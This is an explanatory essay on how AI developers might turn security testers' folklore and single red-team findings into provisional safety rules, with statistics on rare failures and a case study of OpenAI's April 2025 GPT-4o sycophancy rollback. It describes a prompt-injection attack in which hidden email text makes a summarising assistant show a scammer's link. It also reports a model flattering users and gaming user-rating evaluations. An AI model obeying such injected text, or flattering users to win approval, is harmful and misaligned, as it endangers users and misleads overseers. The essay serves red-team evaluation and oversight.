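# Turning Practitioner Security Knowledge into AI Safety Rules Before the Research Exists

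## What practitioner folklore is and why decisions run ahead of research

Practitioner folklore is the body of beliefs, stories and rules of thumb that people in a line of work pass on informally, whether or not anyone has tested them. Computer security has a great deal of it, because people who attack or defend systems learn from the cases they handle and tell their colleagues long before researchers study the same questions. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems employ such people as testers. A company may therefore hear that its system is dangerous in some way, or that a certain safeguard works, when nobody has measured either, and it still has to decide whether to make a rule.

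### Definition and forms

Folklorists use "folklore" to mean the traditions of any group whose members have something in common, such as an occupation. They use the word neutrally, without the everyday suggestion that the traditions are quaint and probably false. *Folklore in Software Engineering* (Enoiu, Malm and Gay, 2026) applies this idea to people who write and test software. Its working definition covers narratives, heuristics (rules of thumb) and artifacts that practitioners pass on informally within occupational groups such as developers, testers and managers, and that shape a group's identity, values and shared knowledge. Under this definition, a belief counts as folklore because people pass it on informally, whether or not it is true.

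They sort folklore by form, mainly into these five:

| Form | Meaning | Example from software work |
|---|---|---|
| Myth | A story that a group believes to be true | Most defects arise at the interfaces between parts of a program |
| Legend | A story with a historical basis | Some programmers are ten times as productive as others |
| Anecdote | An illustrative story from experience | A customer asked for a password and so exposed a leak |
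| Ritual | A symbolic action that people repeat | A formal review meeting, after which everyone expects the software to work |
| Artifact | A material or symbolic object | The moth that engineers taped into a logbook in 1947 as the "first actual case of bug being found" |

Enoiu and colleagues use "myth" for beliefs that research has supported as well as beliefs it has called into question. One of their examples is that removing dead code (code that no longer does anything) improves a program, which Romano and colleagues confirmed in one specific setting. Another is that expertise takes at least 5,000 hours, but Shrikanth and colleagues found that novices often matched experts in both speed and quality.

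The definition rests on a fairly small base of thirteen publications from an informal search, fifteen items of folklore drawn from them, and interviews with twelve practitioners in Sweden. The interviewees had 9 to 41 years of experience, and most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers recruited through their own networks and stopped when they heard no substantially new themes. Interviewees described folklore as both helpful and harmful. It gave them workarounds and context that formal processes lacked, but it also preserved habits that no longer had a reason. Some testers, for instance, still added delays to automated tests because people had needed them when testing by hand. One interviewee described veterans who refused to consider an idea because they had tried it once, some 25 years earlier.

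The study gives good reason to think that practitioner folklore exists and affects what teams decide. It did not measure how often that folklore is right, and a sample of twelve mostly senior software engineers in one country cannot show this. It also did not focus on security testers.

### Three claims inside one story

A piece of security folklore often combines three claims: that a failure happened, that it is common, and that a certain measure prevents it. Each claim needs different evidence, but people who accept one tend to accept the others.

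Warnings about public phone chargers are one example. In March 2025 the US Transportation Security Administration told travellers on Facebook that hackers can install malware through USB ports at airports. According to *Juice Jacking* in Communications of the ACM, the agency added that "we've been told" this is called juice or port jacking, and advised people to bring their own power brick.

Attacking a phone through a tampered charging port is certainly possible. Brian Markus, a co-founder of Aries Security, helped demonstrate the attack at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2011, and anyone can now buy a $180 cable, built for professional testers, that does something similar. But Markus said in Krebs on Security (2023) that he knew of no public accounts of such charging kiosks in the wild. The digital-rights group EFF traced the warnings and found that an FBI field office had relied on a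 2019 article from another US agency, while the periodic news reports mostly recycled earlier ones that also lacked details. Several official bodies agreed about the danger, but on very little evidence. Using a private power brick does keep a phone away from a tampered port, but that is worth a traveller's attention only if tampered ports are a real danger.

Some practitioners have tried to get rid of this kind of advice. Bob Lord, a former adviser to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, launched a campaign against what he calls "hacklore". In an open letter, according to SC Media's *Initiative seeks to quash cybersecurity superstitions*, he asks people to stop repeating old advice such as avoiding public Wi-Fi or deleting cookies, and to recommend measures such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) instead. About 100 security experts joined,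 and The Hacklore Newsletter's *Launching the Hacklore Project!* (2025) credits many of them with refining the recommendations from their own work on compromised accounts. The campaign thus uses practitioners' experience to correct practitioner folklore, and calls for advice based on how attacks actually happen.

Practitioners are most reliable when they report that a failure happened, because a tester who made a system fail can usually show the failure to someone else. The tester knows much less about how common the failure is, having seen only systems that someone chose to have tested. It is even harder to know whether a safeguard prevents attacks, since a defender who installs one and then sees no attack cannot tell whether an attack would have come without it.

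### Red-teaming, advice and binding constraints

Much of the practitioner knowledge that reaches AI developers comes from red-teaming, testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games to cybersecurity and then to AI. Few AI researchers without a military or security background had heard of it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. For systems that generate text or images, red-teaming now covers several jobs that used to be separate. *Organization Matters* (2025) lists searching for security holes, auditing for discriminatory behaviour and checking for harmful output.

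Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) records what its members learned. Part of it is folklore. Security people say that real hackers "don't break in, they log in", and the team takes an AI version from Apruzzese and colleagues, "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". The saying means that attackers seldom use the mathematically sophisticated methods that fill the research literature, because simple tricks work. Some evidence supports this. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 suspect web pages that had slipped past an AI filter for fraudulent sites and found simple alterations, and Microsoft's testers report that basic techniques often worked as well as sophisticated ones, or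 better.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also explain why a red team may learn of a danger first. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, measures kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. When a model gains a new ability, the harms it could cause may not be defined yet, and the red team looks for them without a definition. At Microsoft, however, the red team only identifies risks and must pass its findings to the product teams, which develop the fixes.

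One of the Microsoft team's examples is an AI assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden text, and the assistant obeys the text and shows the user a malicious link. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. If a red team makes this happen once, it has an anecdotal finding, a single observed failure without a controlled study behind it. The red team could advise the product team to take care with links in incoming mail, but the product team could release the assistant anyway. The company could instead decide not to release any email assistant to customers if it can show a link from a message before a separate check has approved that link. That would turn the finding into a binding constraint, a requirement that a design, release or deployment must meet. A company that doubts the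 finding but does not want to ignore it can adopt a provisional constraint, which is equally binding but has a stated reason, an owner, a review date and a condition for removal.

People easily mistake advice for a requirement when it becomes famous. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, has a well-known list of the ten most critical risks to web applications. *OWASP Top Ten*, a set of teaching slides from Radboud University, notes that the list is not a standard, unlike another OWASP document. Developers have to follow the list only if an employer, customer or regulator requires it.

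### Why research arrives late

OWASP, unusually, also admits the delay and plans around it. Researchers have to notice a new weakness, work out how to test for it, build the test into automatic tools and run the tools on many applications, which can take years. For the current edition of its list, OWASP (2025) collected test data on more than 2.8 million applications, but used those data to choose only eight of the ten categories and let a survey of practitioners decide the other two. Failures in the software supply chain (the outside components and build systems that a program depends on) came third on the list. They had the fewest occurrences in the data of any category, but practitioners had voted overwhelmingly to treat them as a top concern. OWASP attributed the low count to the difficulty of testing. That may well be right, though people could give the same explanation for a danger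 that was in fact rare. The known vulnerabilities in this category had the highest average scores for impact and ease of exploitation, which supports the practitioners' view.

Secrecy is a further problem in AI. Developers know what went wrong during training and how a model did on internal tests, but much of this stays inside the company, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can seldom repeat the work because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers may also publish less about their systems' risks because criminals and hostile states could use the information to defeat the safeguards.

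AI models also change while researchers are studying them. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, tracks the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. METR first estimated that this length had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. At the faster rate, by the end of a six-month study, new models can handle tasks more than three times as long as the studied model could. This rate comes largely from software tasks, so it may not hold for other work. Measurement is also struggling to keep up. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest were estimates.

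In the meantime, developers use their own judgment. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports that people building AI agents, systems that take actions with tools as well as answering questions, lacked specific guidance and so decided individually what the risks were. They were better at spotting risks close to their own product than wider harms to society. Better tests would not remove the need for judgment altogether. Companies use test results to decide whether to add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little guidance on how to estimate risk from those results.

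### The evidence dilemma

The choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late is now commonly called the evidence dilemma. The term comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) warns policymakers that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". It adds that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if AI abilities leap suddenly.

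The 2026 edition keeps the dilemma but describes the risks of acting early as more severe. Bengio and colleagues warn that early measures may be "ineffective or even harmful", and that policymakers may entrench measures that do not work. If a bad rule can do damage and then stay in force, rather than just waste some effort, a cautious organisation cannot adopt every rule its testers draw from folklore. It needs a way to choose between proposals and to remove rules that prove to be mistakes.

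Bengio also described two arrangements that might ease the dilemma. Under some frameworks, new evidence of a risk triggers measures that the developer or government specified beforehand. Under others, the developer has to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. When there is no good evidence either way, the first arrangement allows a release and the second blocks it. Neither edition recommends a particular policy, and researchers disagree about how much evidence policymakers should wait for. Both editions are written mainly for governments. A company setting its own release rules is in a somewhat different position because it can see its own test results and can repeal a rule without passing a law.

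### Hard-won skill or repeated error

How much weight a company gives to untested knowledge depends partly on whether it sees folklore as skill that nobody has written down yet or as mostly error that has gained authority through repetition. OWASP takes the first view when it defends its survey, arguing that any experienced security professional can describe problems and trends that do not yet appear in the data. Laurent Bossavit's book *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, which Enoiu and colleagues discuss, argues for the second by showing how anecdotes and opinions turned into "facts" as one writer cited another.

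In April 2026 Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, published *New Myths for Old* on the blog of CERIAS, the university's security research centre. He had spent twenty years criticising the rule that people should change their passwords every month, and he saw the same pattern in the claim that large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) will replace programmers and security analysts. He argues that people skip the analysis and repeat the claim in memos, audit checklists and sales material until nobody examines it, then keep defending the practice after the evidence has turned against it. He also recalls a colleague's warning that practices "based on experience" are brittle when an intelligent adversary can invent a new attack.

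Yet Spafford also defends experience in the same essay, arguing that the expertise that prevents breaches is hard to formalise and comes from years of responding to incidents and watching the same problems recur. A senior engineer may know which systems can tolerate a particular failure. For example, a coding flaw may be harmless behind a layer that checks all input but serious in a service open to the internet. Firms that lay off such engineers lose the ability to tell these cases apart.

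The two positions are compatible. Spafford objects to general claims separated from the cases behind them, but he defends the judgment of someone who knows a particular system. He does not always meet his own standard, though. He asserts in the essay, without measurements, that language models handle novel cases poorly and cannot tell real risk from noise. Claims about what AI cannot do also become outdated quickly because the systems are improving so fast. Spafford does credit the tools with finding flaws in old code, and the abstract of another of his articles, on his CERIAS page, recommends AI-assisted rewriting as part of the remedy.

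He advises keeping experienced people involved in checking a system and demanding testable evidence that it is safe. An organisation can usually do both, but this is hard when an experienced tester is convinced of a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for.

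## Judging what a single red-team finding shows

Suppose a tester tries the hidden-text attack on an email assistant on two different days, and the assistant shows the scammer's link both times. The company now knows the failure can happen, but not how often it will affect customers or whether the tester's proposed safeguard would prevent it.

### What one failure proves

Doctors have the same problem with side effects, which often come to light in a report on a single patient. Researchers usually want larger studies before they blame the drug, but Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that one well-documented report is enough in four situations:

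- The damage consists of the drug itself or of something the body makes from it, such as a urinary stone composed mostly of the drug.
- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as with mouth ulcers where a patient has applied aspirin.
- A physical or chemical test demonstrates the effect. For a suspected allergy to a drug in sunlight, doctors can put the drug on the skin under ultraviolet light and compare patches that lack the drug or the light.
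- The patient has an infection from the same organism that was in the medicine.

The skin test most resembles good red-teaming. A tester can send the assistant the same email with and without the hidden text, several times each. If the bad link appears only with the hidden text, the hidden text is the cause. Aronson and Hauben also warn that a drug may be an innocent bystander, since a stone containing only a little of the drug may have formed for another reason. Likewise, an assistant might show a bad link because it was in the visible part of the email, which would be a different weakness and need a different fix.

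Kaur (2026) quantifies this kind of evidence in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose the test would wrongly report a failure one time in 100 with a model that could not produce it, perhaps because an automatic judge misreads harmless answers. A reproduced failure then multiplies by 100 the odds that the model can produce it, so odds of 1 to 10 become 10 to 1. A clean test hardly changes these odds, because a model that fails very rarely would also nearly always pass.

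A failure can be reproducible without happening every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent each of a fixed set of prompts 100 times at several temperatures. About 5.5% of the answers were failures even at temperature zero, where randomness should be lowest, and about 7.6% were at a temperature of 1. The study used older models such as GPT-4o, so the percentages may be out of date. Even so, a colleague who tries a reported attack once and gets a safe answer has not refuted the report. The company can do more with a count such as "7 of 100 attempts" than with the word "reproduced".

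### From one failure to a rate

Suppose the attack on the email assistant succeeded once in 1,000 attempts. The natural estimate of its success rate is 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 cases in 10 million uses.

That figure is very uncertain, even if customers use the assistant exactly as the testers did. With one success in 1,000 attempts, the standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, or from roughly 250 to 56,000 cases in 10 million uses.

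All 1,000 of the tester's attempts were also attacks, while most email that customers receive is harmless. If one use in 1,000 involved a similar attack, 10 million uses would include 10,000 attacks, and at a success rate of 0.1% about 10 would work. That estimate could be too low, because a scammer who learns which message worked will send only that one. If it works half the time, the same 10,000 attacks would succeed 5,000 times. Both calculations use the same test result, so the number of successful attacks depends mostly on what attackers do.

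If a single failure would be a disaster, a company may not need a good estimate of how often it happens. It may be enough to know that the failure is possible in ordinary use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can turn improbable outputs into eventual certainties. For example, a failure that happens once in a million uses should happen about ten times in 10 million, and the chance that it never happens in that many uses is less than 1 in 20,000.

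### When the tests find nothing

If testers make 300 attempts and none succeed, the true success rate could still be about 1%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes. For small rates the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 attempts, that is 1%.

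Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. It works for samples larger than about 30. Under the rule, a tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of one in a million needs about 3 million tests without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the general point, that showing very small failure rates takes very many trials, to Littlewood and Strigini in 1993.

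The 1% is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate. A company with 300 clean tests has no reason to expect 100,000 failures in 10 million uses. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious limits may backfire when used in later decisions, and recommend using whatever else is known about the likely rate. Drug regulators have had the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, applying the rule to side effects that did not appear in trials can make them look more common than they are.

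Kaur shows how much a clean result is worth by asking which of two rates it favours. The following odds come from Kaur's figures for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests:

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 7 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
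| 0.001% or 0.0005% | Almost even | 2 to 1 for the higher rate |

For common failures, then, a clean test of ordinary size is good evidence. Even one failure can be reassuring, because a 1% rate would have produced about five. For rare failures, a clean test provides almost no evidence. One failure provides more, but still only doubles the odds of the higher rate. A larger set of prompts helps only up to a point. By Kaur's calculation, even 100,000 clean tests could not halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

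This arithmetic assumes independent tests. Three hundred small variations on one message may succeed or fail together, in which case they provide only as much evidence as far fewer than 300 independent tests. Published results often leave this unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports by AI developers and found that they counted different things. OpenAI's result concerned repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. A Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. If a report gives 0% without the number of trials, a reader cannot apply the rule of three. The paper examined one early document from each developer, so it does not show how common this omission is.

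### What testers look for and report

Red-teamers' job is to search for failures, so their results are a poor guide to how often failures occur. Suppose 20 testers make 50 attempts each, and one of them succeeds once. If that tester reports "one in 50", the failure seems to occur 2% of the time. The report is accurate, but the other 19 testers had nothing to report, so the company doesn't see that there was only one success in 1,000 attempts.

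Drug regulators face this problem with voluntary reports from doctors and patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises companies not to use the rate of these reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

Early red-teaming of generative AI seldom left records good enough to correct for this. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises, including Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and a public event at DEF CON. Some teams were chosen experts with few time limits, others were crowdworkers or members of the public with a set time, and some developers used language models to attack language models. The goals ranged from finding specific national security risks to finding anything "harmful".

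These differences affected what the teams found. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untested. Many reports of one weakness might therefore mean that it is common, or only that it is easy to find. Developers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and in one of these they released all 38,961 attacks. They usually disclosed what they had spent on crowdworkers but not on experts. Feffer and colleagues relied on public accounts, so they may have missed better records that the companies kept privately.

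More recent work focuses more on what testers should try to find out than on missing records. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should imitate real users and realistic attackers. They ask who would attack a product, what the attacker would gain, how many such people there are and whether they could keep trying. For instance, an attack that needs unlimited attempts is unrealistic against a service that bans people for attempting it. The calculation about 10 million uses lacks the answers to these questions, which a company can often estimate from its usage records.

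Kaur adds that a failure rate depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how testers choose their samples, as well as on the model. The usual headline figure, the share of attacks that succeed, can therefore mislead. If a red-team campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, failing to break a new model divides the odds that it is dangerous by nine. If the campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of acceptable ones, the same result reduces the odds by only a third. Kaur invented these figures to illustrate the point, and a company will seldom know the real ones, but it can at least try an attack on models it already considers safe before giving the result much weight.

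Broadwater separates finding failures from counting them. Testers who adapt their attacks as they go are good at discovering weaknesses, but their success rate has no clear statistical meaning. To estimate a rate, Broadwater takes about 225 prompts spread across risk categories and repeats each one 20 to 100 times. This makes models easier to compare, but it does not give the failure rate customers will experience, because the prompts come from a benchmark.

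### Whether the proposed fix works

Red-team reports often recommend a fix for the failure they describe. The failure happened without the fix, so it cannot show what the fix would do. Someone has to apply the fix and repeat the attack to find out, even though a convincing failure can make the recommendation seem convincing too.

The number of retries testers need depends on how often the attack worked before. If it succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, a single clean retry is almost no evidence of a change, because 999 retries in 1,000 would have been clean anyway. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 clean attempts to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 0.1%. If the attack used to succeed 90 times in 100 and now fails 100 times in a row, the drop is clear without an elaborate experiment.

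Medical researchers have tried to define when an effect is that obvious. A randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients by chance to receive a treatment or not, is the usual way to separate a treatment's effect from other possible causes of recovery. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, discuss a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blows into the child's mouth while someone closes the clear nostril, and the bead came out within ten seconds.

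They compared the rate of success during the treatment with the rate before it. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 ten-second periods. They counted half a success in that time to avoid dividing by zero, which gave a ratio of 1 to 0.5/720, or 1,440. They did not rely on one case, because people tend to report their successes. They found one case series, with 15 successes in 19 children, and considered that enough to recommend the technique without a trial.

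Glasziou and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that an effect is probably real if the ratio is above 10 and the probability of such a difference arising by chance is below 1%. Hidden differences between patients can easily create a ratio of 2 but rarely one of 10. Weaker evidence misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, which had ratios of only about 2. Glasziou and colleagues say their threshold is a matter of judgment and needs more testing.

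The attack that went from 90 successes in 100 to none easily passes, with a ratio of 180 after the same half-success correction. The comparison is also fair if the testers used the same model and attack and changed only the fix. The bead was a good case for the same reason, since it would have stayed where it was if nobody had done anything.

This result, however, concerns one attack in a laboratory. Glasziou and colleagues class possible future events, such as a stroke, as the hardest outcomes to predict without treatment. An attack on a customer is such an event. Attackers also try something else after a fix. Wang and colleagues report that models trained to resist attacks in a single message remained highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. Testers should therefore vary the attack after a fix. Wang and colleagues recommend that they also test each safeguard separately,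 because a strong one can hide the weakness of another. Even then, they will have shown only that the fix stops the attacks they thought of. The company needs evidence from actual use to learn whether the fix reduces harm to customers.

### When to trust a tester's judgment

Sometimes a tester has only a strong impression and no counts, as some of OpenAI's testers had about a version of GPT-4o in 2025. Whether to trust an impression depends on how the person acquired it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions quickly, expected to disagree about when to trust intuition. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people need long practice in it with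 quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care met both conditions. They could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, but could not at first explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a set of cues from their answers. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, the researchers used them to build a training programme. A company could question an experienced red-teamer in the same way, asking about particular cases instead of general beliefs.

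Stock-picking and long-range political forecasting fail the first condition because they have too few reliable cues. Worse, people learn the wrong lesson in some environments. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them himself, which seemed to confirm his intuition.

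Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that a red-teamer's judgment deserves more trust on some questions than others, though the two did not discuss AI red teams. A tester who tries to make a model misbehave usually sees the result within seconds and can try thousands of times. This is good practice, although each new model may change which tricks work. A tester who judges how often customers will meet a failure gets little feedback, and it comes late. Feedback on whether safeguards work is poorer still, since a month without attacks proves little. Testers can also repeat the physician's mistake in a milder form if they expect a certain weakness, spend most of their time on it, and take the failures they find as proof that it is the main danger.

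Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. It easily leads to overconfidence, because people carry their confidence from tasks they have mastered to tasks they have not. Kahneman was overconfident himself when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. A tester's certainty is therefore weak evidence, and a company learns more by asking how often the tester has made this kind of judgment before and found out whether it was right.

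Software development is one of the few fields where practitioners' beliefs can be checked, because its projects keep detailed histories. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (Shrikanth and Menzies, 2019) took ten beliefs about which files tend to contain bugs from a survey of 395 practitioners and tested them against more than 300,000 changes to files in 37 open-source projects. Only two beliefs had strong support across the projects. The most popular belief, which 76% of practitioners shared, was that files with a complicated history of changes tend to be buggy, but it had weaker support in the data. Only 30% agreed with one of the two well-supported beliefs, that files are more bug-prone when their main contributor wrote less of them.

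The other beliefs may have been true when developers learned them, since large effects appeared in some releases of a project and disappeared in later ones. These projects lacked the regular environment that Kahneman and Klein require, and AI models change at least as quickly as the projects did.

Five older beliefs fared no better when Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, tested them against records that 1,356 developers kept during training courses between 1995 and 2006. They found support for one, that early attention to quality saves work later. The four without clear support included the belief that individual developers differ greatly in performance, which lies behind the legend of the programmer ten times as productive as others.

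Together the two studies supported three of fifteen beliefs. We can't infer from this that a fifth of all folklore is true, because the researchers chose well-known beliefs that their data could address, none specifically about security, and their measures were rough. For example, Shrikanth and Menzies identified bug fixes by looking for words such as "fix", "minor" and "better" in developers' notes. The results do show that a belief's popularity among practitioners is a poor guide to whether it holds in a particular project.

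### Questions to ask of any finding

Feffer and colleagues wrote a set of questions for people planning a red-team exercise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, has two questions for anyone who reports that no harm occurred: how thorough was the search, and how many patients did the researchers follow for how long? The list below adapts these questions and the tests above to a single finding.

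- Which version of the system failed, with which settings and safeguards, and has anyone else made it fail?
- Does the failure go away when the tester removes the supposed cause?
- How many attempts did everyone make, including those who found nothing, and what did they count as an attempt and as a failure?
- Who would do the same thing in real use, how often, and could they keep trying?
- If the tests found no failure, how thorough was the search, and how high a rate does the number of tests still allow?
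- Has anyone repeated the attack with and without the proposed fix, often enough to see a difference, and then varied the attack?
- If the finding rests on a tester's judgment, how often has that person learned whether similar judgments were right?

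## When testers' unease conflicts with good measurements

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Its measurements looked good, but some of the company's expert testers had thought something was wrong with it. Within days it was clear that the model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it.

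### How OpenAI came to launch the update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the company trains a model partly by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The scores come from several "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

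Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, add that engineers had built many versions of the update. The one that won was known inside the company as HH. It went through four kinds of review:

| Review | What OpenAI looked at | Result for HH |
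|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Replies to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the versions |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model seemed to experienced staff who talked with it | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
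| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who received the new version | Users liked it and were more likely to come back daily |

The safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for problems such as deception, but mostly to track its overall progress. Its release process had no sycophancy test, although its guidelines prohibited models from being sycophantic and Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

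OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It sided with the users in the A/B test and released HH to everyone on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it could see the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday the 28th it began a full rollback, which took about a day. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches based on qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

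The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion stayed outside the formal test. But if the testers had named the fault, OpenAI could have had someone check for it before launch, which is much harder when testers have only a vague feeling that something is off.

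### What the good A/B result was worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the A/B test could do to answer the testers. Suppose that 5% of updates are seriously flawed, and that testers object to 60% of flawed updates and 15% of sound ones. Suppose also that A/B tests look good for 80% of flawed updates and 90% of sound ones, whether or not the testers objected. In 4,000 updates, the numbers would be:

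| Evidence | Flawed updates | Sound updates | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| Testers object | 120 | 570 | 17% |
| Testers object, but the A/B test looks good | 96 | 513 | 16% |

The objection more than triples the chance of a flaw, and the good A/B result lowers it by only about one and a half percentage points. Flawed updates get good A/B results nearly as often as sound ones, so a good result is weak evidence that the company's update is sound.

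Now suppose the flaw is sycophancy and the company runs a test for it that 20% of flawed updates and 90% of sound ones pass. Of the 690 updates that testers objected to, 24 flawed and 513 sound ones would pass. The chance of a flaw in an update that passed would be about 4%, slightly lower than before anyone objected, so a pass would properly answer the testers' objection. A good result on a test that cannot detect a flaw gives a company almost no reason to dismiss a warning about that flaw.

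The real A/B test may have been misleading. OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on users' ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also do well in the test. If 95% of sycophantic updates looked good to users, compared with 90% of sound ones, a good result would *raise* the chance that an update was flawed, from 17% to 18%. The offline evaluations were separate from the users' ratings, but OpenAI admitted that they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behaviour.

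At a 16% chance of a serious flaw, HH was probably fine, so this was not reason enough for OpenAI to scrap it. But the company could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them and had other people look for the same thing. A short delay to do this would have done little harm compared with what followed.

### How much one case can show

People know about this case because the testers turned out to be right, so it is weak evidence that companies should trust their testers over their metrics. If testers had said that an earlier update felt off and it had then done well, nobody would have written a public account of it. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise such objections or how often the objections are false alarms, and no other developer seems to have either.

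In the invented example, how much weight an objection deserves depends on the missing number, the share of sound updates that testers object to. If testers objected to half of all sound updates instead of 15%, an objection would raise the chance of a flaw only from 5% to 6%, and OpenAI would have been right to give it little weight. If they objected to just 2%, the chance would be 61%. At the original 15%, blocking every update that testers disliked would stop 120 flawed updates but also hold back 570 sound ones, and 80 flawed updates would still get through.

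The number of testers also matters. If 20 people try a sound update and each has a 5% chance of disliking it for some unrelated reason, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them objects. Objections from "some expert testers" could therefore be common even when updates are sound. A shared judgment by the team that looks after the model's tone, which is what Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, would be much stronger evidence. Such a team also gets quick feedback on how a model talks, and intuition needs quick feedback to be trustworthy.

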